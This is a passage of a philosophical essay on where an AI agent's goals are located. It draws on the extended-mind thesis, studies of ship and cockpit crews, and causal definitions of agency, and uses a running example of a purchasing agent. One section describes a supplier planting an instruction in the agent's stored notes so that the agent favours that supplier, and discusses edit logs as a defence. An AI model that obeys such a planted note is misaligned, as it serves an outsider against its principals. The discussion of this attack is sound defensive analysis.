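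With β = 0.1 and r = 1 second, a store running inside the agent's own program allows about 950 lookups per step if the software that encodes the queries also runs locally. A remote database with a remote encoder allows 0.36, which is less than one full lookup per step. By this measure, Otto's notebook is too slow to be working memory, but it can still serve as long-term memory.

A fast store is eligible to be part of the agent, but Khan and Lipizzi hold that it becomes a part when the loop is wired to consult it. They show the difference with two experiments. In the first, models planned a trip with a user but could see only the last four messages. They saved up to 17 notes in a fast store and searched it once, at the end, getting back at most eight notes. Some of those eight were duplicates, so the models missed some of the traveller's requirements that were still in the store. Khan and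 Lipizzi do not count this store as working memory, because the models hardly consulted it.

In the second experiment, a model sorted 24 security alerts, half of which were reworded repeats. Before each investigation, code searched the store and blocked the investigation if the agent had already done it. All the searches in a turn of six alerts had to finish within 100 milliseconds. With the fast store, the agent repeated no investigations. When the researchers added a delay of 110 milliseconds to each search, no search finished in time, and the agent repeated an average of 7.2 of the 12 investigations. The results were the same for both models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini.

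The delay did this damage only because the researchers had set a time limit shorter than one slow search. Another set-up, which pasted the store's contents into the prompt once per turn, let through only about half a repeat on average. So the experiment is good evidence that slow stores lead engineers to skip checks, but weaker evidence that speed marks the boundary of an agent. Khan and Lipizzi accept Adams and Aizawa's point that no measurement of coupling can prove that a store is part of a mind. Their claim depends on functionalism, the view that something is a memory because of the job it does, and they note that their engineering results hold without it. Speed probably matters even less for goals, because an agent needn't search for a controller file that is already in its prompt.

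How the parts are connected matters more, and here the two papers conflict. Smart and colleagues think a store has a weaker claim to extend the model if outside software starts the lookup. In Khan and Lipizzi's best case, outside software starts every lookup and can overrule the model. The conflict mostly disappears because Smart and colleagues ask whether the model is extended, whereas Khan and Lipizzi ask about the whole agent, including the loop. If the goal belongs to the pair (M, C), as it would on Harris's version, it makes little difference which half of the pair starts the lookup.

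### The conditions applied to the harness

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, compare the text in front of the model to working memory, the weights to long-term knowledge and the harness's storage to a notebook. But a harness stores several kinds of thing, and they fare differently under the four conditions. Take the purchasing agent's store of past notes, its controller file and the price-ranking script.

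The controller file meets the test of constant use better than Otto's notebook does, because the model reads it at every step. The script also meets the test, since the agent runs it for every order. Whether the store of notes does depends on how often the agent searches it, and it fails if the agent searches as rarely as the trip planners did.

The controller file is the easiest to access because it needs no lookup. The notes are accessible only if a search finds the right one, and a search that returns eight results can miss a relevant note ranked ninth. The script is an awkward case because the model receives only its results and need not open the file that holds the rule, whereas Otto reads the entry that guides him.

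Automatic trust is harder to judge because it depends on the model. Smart and colleagues could not assume that their model used the passages it received, so they had to look for signs in its answers that it did. Models generally follow their standing instructions, but not always. The agent evidently trusts the script, since it has been ordering from the top of the list for months.

The script has a fairly strong claim to past endorsement, the strongest of the three, because the agent wrote it to solve a problem and chose to keep it. Whether a model can consciously accept anything is a separate question. People wrote the controller file, at least at first. Notes can come from anywhere, including a harness that saves records automatically. The store of notes therefore has the weakest claim, even though it looks most like Otto's notebook.

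The script also does not face an objection that works well against notebooks. Gertler (2007), in *Overextending the mind?*, accepts the parity principle but reaches the opposite conclusion, that stored beliefs are not part of the mind even when they are in the brain. On this view, the mind includes only what a person is currently thinking or experiencing. Gertler's draft *The Narrow Mind* gives one reason, which is that the notebook affects what Otto does only by changing what he is thinking. A similar argument applies to an agent's notes, which affect the model only through the prompt.

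It does not apply to code that acts without consulting the model. The guard in Khan and Lipizzi's experiment stopped investigations that the model had decided to start. If the purchasing agent's script placed orders as well as ranking suppliers, its sorting rule would determine what the firm bought, whatever the model was processing at the time. Gertler considers a similar case, in which Otto programs a robot with his own information, and finds it absurd to count the robot's movements as Otto's behaviour. This seems less absurd with software, because if the script ordered the wrong parts overnight, the firm would say that its purchasing agent had done it.

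### Whether goals extend as easily as memories

Clark and Chalmers argue at length about beliefs but hardly discuss desires. In the museum story, Otto's wish to see the exhibition is an ordinary conscious desire, and only the address is in the notebook. Their one remark about extended desire is a parenthetical suggestion that a waiter at a favourite restaurant, who might store a customer's beliefs about favourite meals, might even count as a case of it. They don't argue for this, and the example is weak because knowing what somebody likes is different from liking it. If the customer fancied fish one evening and the waiter brought the usual steak, we would say that the waiter had got it wrong, because the customer's own inclination determines what they want, whatever the waiter remembers.

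*Minds materials and metaphors* (2024) states the thesis more broadly, as covering both beliefs and desires, although the paper recommends a fictionalist alternative, roughly that we treat talk of mental states as a useful fiction. *Two versions of the extended mind thesis* argues that the interesting form of the thesis concerns only standing states, which persist when nobody is thinking about them. A goal that an agent keeps for seven months would be such a state.

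The parity principle doesn't distinguish beliefs from desires, but the condition of automatic trust does. A stored address works as a belief if Otto takes it to be true, while a stored goal works as a desire only if reading it moves him to act. He could read "go to the museum today", remember writing it and stay at home because he no longer feels like going. The argument is therefore considerably weaker for people's goals than for their memories.

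This weakness applies only partly to AI agents. Developers train models to follow instructions, so a written goal usually does lead the model to act. A frozen model also has nowhere else to keep a particular goal between sessions. Its weights may hold a general tendency to be helpful, but they don't contain the instruction to secure reliable parts for this factory. If someone deleted that instruction overnight, the model would start work in the morning with no record that it was supposed to buy anything. The case for extension therefore looks at least as strong for an agent's specific instructions as for Otto's address.

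The script, however, doesn't state a goal. Even if it is part of the agent, it could function as a mistaken belief. Otto's twin walks to 51st Street because of a wrong entry in his notebook, but he still wants to see the exhibition. Likewise, the script may amount to a standing belief that the cheapest supplier will deliver on time. So we can use the four conditions to establish that something belongs to K and still not know whether it has changed what the agent wants or only what it believes.

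The agent's response to the mistake would distinguish the two. When the twin finds no museum on 51st Street, he will presumably ask for directions and correct his notebook. The late deliveries test the purchasing agent in the same way, but if it never checks whether the parts arrived, there is no response to judge by. In that case, we can't use the extended-mind argument to tell whether the agent pursues low prices because of a desire or an unnoticed error.

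### Notes of unknown authorship

Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe the new information if someone had tampered with his notebook, and they leave the question open. Tampering would be rare for Otto, but an agent faces this problem all the time because a frozen model has no memory of writing its notes. It has only the text to go on, and a forged note can look exactly like one that the agent wrote last week. Entries in the agent's files may come from an earlier session, another copy of the model, an employee, or a supplier whose email the agent saved.

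*The Narrow Mind* describes a human version of this. Otto and his twin brother Ingo both have Alzheimer's disease and share one notebook. Neither can tell who wrote which entry, and each trusts them all. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, it is also part of Ingo's, and a single entry is literally a belief of both. Gertler thinks this counts against the thesis because it threatens the intuition that each of us has special access to our own mind. Several agents that load the same skill library are in the brothers' position. Their privacy is not a concern, but one bad entry could change what all of them pursue.

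Suppose a supplier gets a line into the purchasing agent's notes with an instruction to put that supplier's firm first. If we drop the fourth condition, as Clark and Chalmers are inclined to do, the line becomes part of the agent once the agent regularly consults and trusts it. The supplier has then changed the agent's goal, or at least its beliefs, and the change is as much the agent's own as anything else in its files. If we keep the condition, the line is not part of the agent, but neither the model nor a human reviewer can tell this from the text alone, because it depends on the line's history. Someone therefore has to record who made each edit and keep the record where neither the agent nor its suppliers can alter it.

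Even a requirement of past endorsement can be too easy to satisfy. Gertler imagines an evil demon that controls the thoughts of a woman named Elsa. Elsa willingly gave the demon control because she mistook it for a benevolent being, so in a sense she endorsed in advance whatever it makes her believe. An agent that subscribes to a public skill library does something similar, because it accepts in advance whatever strangers later add. To exclude such cases, the requirement would have to be that the agent accepts each entry individually.

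Otto's automatic trust in his notebook helps make it part of him, but the same kind of trust makes a planted note effective. A purchasing agent that checked each note against the delivery records before acting on it would be harder to mislead, though by Clark and Chalmers's third condition its notes would be less clearly part of it. The people responsible for the agent should probably accept that trade-off.

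## What studies of ship and cockpit crews show about where goals sit

Otto relies on his notebook, but he is still at the centre of the system they form together. Harris compares that system to a ship's navigation team, which has several people, many instruments and no obvious centre. Such teams are the best-known example in research on *distributed cognition*, which treats thinking as a process that runs across people, instruments and procedures.

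Under the extended-mind view, we try to identify K, the part of the harness that can change an agent's goal. If goals can be distributed across a system, as thinking can, there may be no such part. A system's goal might depend on who does which job, what information reaches them and who checks the result. Someone could then change the goal by rearranging the jobs, without editing any file that mentions a goal.

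The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed this approach by watching crews at work. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he recalls that he meant to study how individual navigators think, and realised only after his first period at sea that the team divided the thinking among its members. He recorded and transcribed what the sailors said, and gave them and their ship invented names. Much of what a team knows can be observed directly, on charts, in logs and in spoken numbers, whereas a psychologist has to infer what is in someone's head. But an observer on a working ship can't change one thing and hold the rest constant.

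### One position fix

One person usually navigates in open water, but near land the work becomes too much for one person and a team of up to ten takes over. Charles Bazerman, in his contribution to *Review Symposium* (1996), describes the routine on Hutchins's ship, which he calls the USS Palau, as it passed through San Diego harbour. The team worked out the ship's position about every three minutes.

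One sailor announces over an intercom when to take the measurements. Two others, one on each side of the ship, then measure the bearings (directions in degrees clockwise from north) of three landmarks the team has already chosen. They look through an alidade, a sight that lines up the view with a scale driven by the gyrocompass, which finds true north. A recorder on the bridge writes the three numbers in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter sets each number on a hoey, a kind of protractor, and draws a line on the chart. If a lighthouse bears 060 degrees from the ship, the ship must be on the line that runs from the lighthouse at 240 degrees, the opposite direction. Two lines are enough for a position, but the team draws three. These rarely meet exactly, so they form a small triangle, and the team takes the ship to be inside it. Meanwhile another sailor measures the depth of the water.

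The bearing taker needs to recognise the landmark, read the scale and speak at the right time. Seifert and Hutchins point out in *Learning from Error* that, for this person, a bearing may be no more than three digits. The plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier paper by Hutchins, explains that the three-minute interval also saves the plotter arithmetic. A ship moving at one knot covers about 101 yards in three minutes, so the plotter can measure the distance between two fixes in yards and divide by 100 to get the speed in knots.

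The goal of bringing the ship in safely sits in several places, including the captain's orders to enter the harbour and the naval regulations that require the fixes. *Social Structure and Goal Structure* (2020), a set of extracts from Hutchins's book, describes how a hierarchy can divide people's attention among nested goals. The officer directing the ship wants to reach the pier, the navigator wants to know the position, and the plotter wants three lines that nearly meet. The bearing taker wants the right number, and could do this job perfectly without knowing where the ship was going.

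Such narrow jobs can lead to errors. Seifert and Hutchins saw surprisingly many, although the teams caught and corrected virtually all of them before they reached anyone outside the team. Bearing takers often didn't notice when a reading made no sense as a direction, because they weren't thinking of it as one. The plotter caught many of these errors, since one wrong bearing makes the triangle larger. But this check fails if all three bearings are wrong by the same amount and the ship is on the circle that passes through the three landmarks, because the lines still meet at a single point, but in the wrong place.

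Other errors came from answering the wrong question rather than misreading a scale. One novice had to work out how far west the ship could sail and still be back at the harbour by 16:00. It was noon, and the ship was already west of the entrance. He marked off four hours' sailing from the harbour, which put the turning point too far out for the ship to return in time. He should have subtracted the time needed to get home from the four hours and halved the remainder. If home is an hour away, the ship can go west for another hour and a half. A more experienced sailor objected that the captain would not keep going west until that point if he wanted to be back by 16:00. The novice had measured correctly, but the other man noticed the mistake because he was thinking about what the answer was for.

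### The loss of the gyrocompass

The clearest human parallel to an agent that improves without new weights is a ship's crew adapting to an emergency. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes how an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass, a vital navigational instrument, while a large ship was entering harbour. The same team had to keep working out the ship's position without it.

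Without a gyrocompass, the alidade gives only a relative bearing, the angle between the ship's bow and the landmark. To draw a line on the chart, someone has to do a sum:

true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

The compass heading comes from a magnetic compass. Deviation corrects for the effect of the ship's metal on that compass, and variation corrects for the difference between magnetic north and true north. A relative bearing of 120 degrees, a heading of 10, a deviation of 2 and a variation of 14 add up to a true bearing of 146 degrees.

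This takes three additions for each line and nine for each fix. The last three terms don't depend on the landmark, so if the ship holds its heading, one person can add them up once and pass the total to a colleague, who adds it to each relative bearing. This cuts the additions from nine to five and lets two people share them. The order of the additions therefore affects who can do which part.

According to Hutchins, the team searched rather chaotically, trying different ways of calculating and of sharing the work, before it settled into a stable arrangement. In retrospect it looked like a solution a good designer would have produced, but nobody had designed it. Some of it came from deliberate thought, while the division of labour came from individuals each adjusting to what they took to be the demands of their own job. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before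 any of its members did.

Two people can develop a routine without thinking of it as one. One is short of time and leaves a calculation half done, the other finishes it because the position has to be plotted on time, and both do the same at the next fix until it becomes routine. In the notation used for software agents, with P for the people and C for everything else, the team went from (P, C) to (P, C′). The comparison isn't exact, because people learn, and Hutchins allows that the participants may have learned the new arrangement once it existed. A frozen model can't do that, so a software agent has to store all of any such discovery in its files.

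Local adjustments can also make a system worse, as Luna's repeated cuts to its own history did in Xu's experiment. The ship's team could soon see whether its method worked, because every position fix gave it a new triangle to look at. Luna had no comparable way to see whether a cut had helped.

The goal apparently stayed the same throughout the emergency, although the method changed a great deal. The sailors still had their orders and didn't want to run aground, the routine still required fixes, and the chart still showed the shoals. Because all of these supported the same goal, we can't tell from watching the team which of them kept it in place. This was also one incident on one ship, and no second team faced the same failure under different orders.

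### A cockpit's memory for speed

Airliners give a more precise example, because some of the targets are numbers on a dial. An airliner's wing is shaped for fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the pilots extend panels called slats and flaps, which make the wing larger and give it more lift. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. Below that speed, the aircraft comes too close to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. The pilots can't extend all the panels early, because the force of the air at high speed strains them.

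Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), explains how crews of the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 keep track of the speeds they need for landing. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when there is little else to do, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display. If it is 121,600 pounds, the pilot opens a booklet at the card for 122,000 and props it up where both pilots can see it. The card gives minimum speeds of 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats extended and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees. The pilot reads out the speeds, and each pilot slides four small markers, called *speed bugs*, to those positions on the rim of their own airspeed dial.

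Later, as the aircraft slows, the needle moves towards the first marker. The pilot who is flying calls for the next setting, and the other pilot moves the handle. Neither has to remember 227 or read it again, though they do have to remember what each marker means. Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call the markers memory aids, as people often do, because the pilots' memories are no better than before. The pilots have swapped a memory task for the easier one of seeing whether a needle is near a marker. He calls the markers "part of the process by which the cockpit system remembers speeds".

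An orange marker called the salmon bug shows the target speed during the final approach. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points anywhere at the marker, the pilot can tell that the aircraft is within five knots of the target. Pilots found this use for the width, which the designers had never planned. An engineer who wrote the specification for the airspeed dial on two Boeing models told Hutchins that the document doesn't state how wide the base should be.

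Hutchins had observed more than 100 flights, but his account is a stylised description of the procedure and doesn't compare crews with and without markers. He also says that we can't know how well the pilots remember the speeds. A later paper, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, argues that his description of the cockpit is inadequate. The general point that instruments affect performance has better evidence, because engineers have changed the instruments. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how new displays and control layouts changed what pilots had to perceive and work out, and how well they flew.

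The minimum speeds on the card are facts about the aircraft, so a pilot who opens the booklet at the wrong page gives the cockpit something like a false belief. The landing speed is a target, and it is a compromise, because a faster aircraft is easier to control in the air but harder to stop on the runway. Engineers made that compromise long before the flight, and the pilots use the resulting speed without working it out again.

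The orange marker also differs from the other four in showing the speed set for the autothrottle, a device that adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed. Moving one of the four ordinary markers changes only what the pilots see, but changing the autothrottle setting while the device is on makes the aircraft speed up or slow down even if nobody is looking at the dial. That comes much closer to changing a goal. The purchasing agent's script is like an ordinary marker if it only ranks suppliers for the model to consider, and like the autothrottle setting if it also places the orders.

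### Autopilots with the wrong target

In a normal landing, the pilots' goal matches what the instruments are set to achieve, so the two are hard to tell apart. The difference becomes clear when pilots make errors with autopilots. Most autopilots have several *modes*, and the same input can have different effects in each. *Mode confusion* occurs when pilots act as though the autopilot were in one mode while it is in another.

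A standard example is the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 that descended far too steeply towards Strasbourg and hit a mountain, killing 87 people. Pilots of that model used the same knob to set a descent as either an angle or a vertical speed. Entering 33 in one mode meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at 140 knots is a descent of about 800 feet per minute. In the other mode, it meant 3,300 feet per minute. The investigators could not establish exactly what the crew had done, but confusion between these modes is a leading explanation. If it is right, the pilots intended a gentle descent while the autopilot was set for a steep one.

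Nadine Sarter and David Woods questioned airline pilots about such surprises and watched others fly in simulators. In their 1995 paper *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, they attribute the problem to gaps in pilots' understanding of the modes and to displays that give poor feedback. A pilot could also lose track of the mode without touching anything, because some autopilots change modes by themselves when the aircraft reaches a certain altitude or speed.

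These cases are more informative about goals than a normal flight because the pilot's intention and the autopilot's target differ. The aircraft follows the autopilot's target until somebody notices. The device therefore determines which goal is pursued over the next few seconds, but the pilots usually determine it over the whole flight, because they see that something is wrong and take over. How long the wrong target lasts depends on the feedback they get. Similarly, the purchasing agent's script determines which goal each order serves, and the model's preference for reliability could prevail over several months only if something alerted the model to the late deliveries.

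A device can also take people where they don't want to go when its target is right. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) examines the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground near Nantucket in 1995. The cable to its satellite antenna had come loose soon after the ship left Bermuda. The navigation receiver switched to estimating the position from speed and heading, and the autopilot kept steering by those estimates. By the time the ship grounded, it was about 17 miles off course. The autopilot was set to follow the crew's planned route to Boston, but the position it used was wrong. Lützhöft and Dekker argue that automation creates new ways for errors to arise, postpones their consequences and delays the chance to detect them.

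Anyone who saw only the ship's track might have thought the shoals were its intended destination. The purchasing agent's orders leave the same doubt about the agent's target. An officer on the ship could have resolved the doubt by looking at the receiver's display, which showed that the receiver was estimating the ship's position. In a software agent, someone would have to look for both the target and the information the agent uses to reach it.

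### Practice that drifts from the written rules

The crews in these examples mostly followed their procedures. Scott Snook studied a case in which several groups had gradually stopped following theirs. In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook argues that no single failure explains the shootdown. He uses the term *practical drift* for the way everyday practice slowly moves away from written procedure.

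A written rule required fighters to sweep the area before any other aircraft entered. The Army helicopters routinely flew in earlier, but the fighter pilots still assumed that they were the first aircraft there. Each group's habit had worked well enough while the groups had little contact. On the day of the accident, fighters following the written rule met helicopters following the local practice, and neither group knew about the difference.

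Nobody in this case wanted a different outcome from the one in the orders. People adjusted their own work to make it easier, as the ship's team did after the gyrocompass failed, and the adjustments had no bad effect for a long time. That makes practical drift hard to spot from inside. The case also suggests that a written order doesn't fix what an organisation does, because the order about sweeping the area was still in force that morning. Language-model agents can also drift from their written instructions during long tasks, though the causes may be different.

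Snook reconstructed a single accident, so the study shows how drift can contribute to an accident but not how often it does. Organisations routinely depart from their procedures, usually without harm, but investigators look closely at the departures that came before a disaster.

### What crew members bring to the job

People on a ship have some goals that don't come from their orders, such as getting home alive, keeping their rank and having their colleagues' respect. Hutchins says that a team contains people whom we can't describe entirely in computational terms. In the extracts from his book, he asks why a bearing taker should cooperate, and answers that doing the job adequately is "the currency of social interaction". Bazerman doubts that military discipline is enough to explain this cooperation, since teams on merchant ships and yachts navigate in much the same way.

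These motives matter most when a procedure fails. Members of the navigation team watch parts of the work that aren't their own, and take over from a colleague who gets stuck. The rules wouldn't have to cover every such case, because someone who wants to avoid the rocks has a reason to speak up. The experienced sailor who corrected the novice is a small example.

But a crew's behaviour doesn't reveal all its goals. In one exchange in the extracts, a student said that people in a car factory mostly make cars. A colleague called Roy replied that perhaps they were making social relationships, and the cars were a side effect. Most days at the factory would look the same either way. We would expect different behaviour only if, say, the workers had to choose between the production line and their friends.

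Graham Button, another critic, doubts that we need to attribute thinking to the whole team. In his *Book Review* (1997), he praises Hutchins's account of navigation but argues that we could drop all the talk of cognition and computation and still explain how the team works just as well. At the opposite extreme, Bruno Latour, another contributor to the 1996 symposium, takes the book to show that cognition has nothing to do with individual minds. Hutchins's evidence doesn't support that, since the bearing taker still has to recognise a landmark and the pilots still have to know what the markers mean.

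Button's objection is harder to answer, and it applies to goals as well. Describing how a ship's crew divides its work doesn't show that the ship wants anything. But a pursued goal is defined by what behaviour promotes, so a crew as a whole can have one without itself wanting anything. This leaves the more modest, more testable claim that the outcome can depend on how people and instruments are organised as well as on what each person wants.

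### Crews and software agents

Hutchins's method should work better on software than on ships. He had to reconstruct the flow of information from recordings, whereas a harness can log every prompt, file and tool result. Anyone with the logs could trace how the delivery records used to reach the purchasing agent's model and find the week they stopped arriving.

The logs would also show how much the model's job has come to resemble the bearing taker's, now that the model passes on the top name from a list. On the ship, the plotter then turns the digits back into directions, and a wrong one shows up on the chart. The firm has no plotter, so the information about reliability is lost for good unless some later step compares the orders with what actually arrived. On a distributed account, the agent's original concern for reliability therefore depended on a step in the routine, which the script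 replaced, and was not located in any one file.

Restoring the step inside the script might be enough. Another option, based on practice aboard ships, is to give the comparison to a separate part of the system. Seifert and Hutchins list four things that someone needs to catch an error: access to it, knowledge of how the work should go, attention, and a suitable perspective. Some ships appoint an *evaluator*, a qualified navigator who monitors the others and does none of the calculations. This takes a skilled navigator away from the calculations, so the team may make more mistakes, but it also catches more of them.

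A second copy of the same model could evaluate the purchasing agent, provided that it can read the delivery records. If it can read only the script's output, it has no better access than the first copy. Having the copies share everything may not solve the problem either. Hutchins simulated groups of small neural networks that exchanged information and found that more communication did not always improve the result. Copies of a model that all load the same notes could easily make the same mistake.

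Sailors gain some of the knowledge they need to correct one another by moving from job to job. They start by taking bearings and move on to plotting, so the plotter has usually done the job that produced the error. A model doesn't progress through jobs this way, but the same weights may be able to do every job in the system if the harness supplies the right information. In a later project described in *Embodied Practices of Ship Navigation*, Hutchins proposed that a team's ability to cope with disruption also depends partly on how navigators use their bodies. If so, a text-based agent has no obvious counterpart to that part of the team's ability.

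Accountability carries over least well from crews to AI systems. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a summary of the navigation study, notes that the ship's records tie each reading to a role, not a person. When sailors swap jobs informally, only they know who did what. That may be good enough when the captain can ask them the next day. A frozen model can't remember yesterday's decision, and it can't be demoted. The firm therefore has to learn from its records what a captain could learn by asking the crew, and a person at the firm has to answer for the orders.

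The firm has one advantage over a navigation team, because most purchases can wait a day. The sailors on the Palau had to improvise because the ship kept moving and the next position fix was always due. When its routine stops making sense, the agent can hold the order and ask someone what the parts are for.

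## The view that goals are attributed from behaviour and tested by intervention

The three views so far locate the goal in the weights, in the agent's own files, or in the organisation of a whole team and its instruments. On a fourth view, a system has a goal if assuming that it has one lets us predict its behaviour well. To find out which goal it has, we change its environment and see whether its behaviour adapts to the change.

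The first half of this idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. In the *physical stance*, we predict its behaviour from its physical make-up. In the *design stance*, we predict its behaviour from the job its makers built it to do. In the *intentional stance*, we assume that it has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. We couldn't feasibly trace the billions of calculations behind one of the purchasing agent's orders, but if we assume that the agent wants reliable parts, we can predict that it will avoid a supplier with a record of late deliveries.

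We can take the intentional stance towards anything, including Wilson, the volleyball that the stranded hero of the film *Cast Away* treats as a friend. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, explain that the stance gains us nothing with Wilson because the ball moves only when something pushes it, so physics already predicts everything it does. If the hero's brother joined him on the island and both tried to guess what Wilson wanted, nothing would make their guesses converge. By contrast, two people who make the same wrong guess about a chatbot will both learn from its next reply.

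Keeling and Street read Dennett as holding that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour efficiently, accurately and robustly in this way, and that there is nothing more to having them. Most philosophers think more is needed.

### Quasi-desires and threads of memory

David Chalmers, who helped invent Otto and his notebook, avoids that dispute by using different terms. In a Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that the language models people talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. On his definition, quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025), a system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret it from its behaviour, under a suitable scheme, as desiring something. This definition leaves open whether the system really desires anything.

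Chalmers admits that even simple systems can have quasi-desires. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map has a quasi-desire to cover the whole flat. Congdon complains that ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, would have quasi-desires too, so the term doesn't capture whatever is special about modern systems. This objection matters for questions about minds, but much less for questions about goals, because a purchasing agent that merely quasi-desires low prices orders the same parts as one that truly wants them.

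Chalmers also asks what has the quasi-desires. The weights don't qualify, because they are only numbers and compute nothing until a machine runs them. A particular machine doesn't qualify either, because providers run many conversations on the same chips and move a conversation from one chip to another. They can even switch models in the middle of a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. Chalmers settles on a *thread*, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the record of the conversation from the one before. A thread is a virtual object. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains this with Chalmers's comparison to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasting although no single computer holds it.

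The purchasing agent's thread would run through its files, since they carry the record from one session to the next. If the firm installed a newer model and kept the files, Chalmers's account suggests that the same agent would continue, though its goal might change. Congdon points out that a prompt telling a model to play a villain reverses its quasi-desires at once, even though the thread continues.

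The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting character in a conversation is an illusion. In a passage that Keeling and Street quote, he notes that data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may process successive steps of the same conversation. Only the text of the conversation connects these steps.

Keeling and Street reply that passing a conversation between two copies of a model is unlike passing a patient to a new doctor who has only the old doctor's notes, because the copies have identical dispositions as well as the same text. They also think Birch looks for the character in the wrong place, and that it exists in the conversation, much as the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride* is a role that several men take in turn.

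They test this against a harder case, in which a woman called Roberta plays a ruthless queen in Dungeons & Dragons. We could predict Roberta's moves from the queen's desires, but we do better with her own desire for an enjoyable game, which also explains what happens when the players stop pretending and argue about the rules. So the queen has no mind of her own. Keeling and Street think a chatbot's character is different because there is no player behind it, and they cite early evidence that models show no recognisable psychology outside conversations. If that evidence turned out to be wrong, the player's goals would matter more than the character's.

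They argue only that all this is plausible, assuming that something like Dennett's view is right. The dispute matters less to the question of goals than one might expect. Even if every step is a separate event, a thousand steps that each read the words "secure reliable supplies" will tend to push in the same direction. And a lasting character may not have a lasting goal, since Keeling and Street allow that a character can change its outlook gradually, as a child does in growing up, and still be the same character.

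*The Artificial Self* argues that an AI's identity can be coherently drawn in many ways, including around the running instance, the model or the persona. Anyone who attributes a goal to an AI therefore has to say which of these has it. They also need evidence beyond ordinary behaviour, because the purchasing agent's orders in its first six months fit both a goal of low prices and a goal of reliable supply.

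### How Discovering Agents looks for a goal

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into an experiment by defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if someone fitted a wider pipe.

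Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

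and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30.

The *object-level variables* describe what happens in one run. D is the direction the mouse chooses, X is the square where it ends up, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. Each has a *mechanism variable*, written with a tilde, which sets how it depends on the others. X̃ is the slipperiness of the ice, Ũ is the rule for where the cheese goes, and D̃ is the mouse's rule for choosing a direction.

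An experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable. Pushing the mouse to the left in a single run is an object-level intervention, and the mouse cannot adapt to it. Changing q from 0.9 to 0.1 for all later runs is a mechanism intervention. Once the mouse has learned about the change, it should go left, because the cheese is now more likely to be there. Changing p to 0.25 has the same effect, because the mouse now usually slips and has to aim away from the cheese to reach it.

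To draw the graph, the experimenter holds every variable fixed except two, changes one of them and draws an arrow if the other responds. For the mouse, this gives D → X → U, an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable, and two arrows into the mouse's rule, X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃. The mouse adapts both to the ice and to the position of the cheese, so the graph doesn't yet show which of them it is after. Kenton and colleagues therefore make two more checks on each arrow W̃ → Ṽ between mechanisms:

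1. Stop W from affecting anything further along. If Ṽ still responds to W̃, then W matters for its own sake.
2. Stop V from affecting anything further along. If the response disappears, then V was responding because of its effects.

They call an arrow that passes both checks *terminal*. The arrow from the ice fails the first check, because a mouse whose position has no effect on getting the cheese has no reason to adapt to the ice. The arrow from the cheese passes both. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility, or goal, if one leads out of it. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

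Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the correct decisions, goals and agents under five assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent responds optimally to every change, which requires it to know about the change.

By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, the process of training a network by trial and error counts as an agent, but the finished network generally does not, because its behaviour no longer adapts. A frozen language model inside a harness can still count as an agent, because new evidence can reach it through its prompt and it can rewrite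 its own files.

### How Measuring Goal-Directedness scores behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), two of whom helped write the earlier paper, object that its method never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. In their example, a mouse observes whether the cheese is on the left or the right and then moves. We can draw the cheese's position as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, or as a mechanism to which the mouse's rule adapts. The causal facts are the same either way, but the earlier method finds an agent only when the position is drawn as a mechanism.

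Kenton and colleagues themselves accept that if the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the graph, the procedure will label the mouse's position as its goal.

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG. They start with a utility function U, a rule that gives each outcome a number. For each level of success at U that the system could reach, they take the most random behaviour that reaches it, so as to assume nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. They then pick whichever of these models best predicts the real behaviour, and measure how much better it predicts than blind guessing:

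MEG = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n) ) ]

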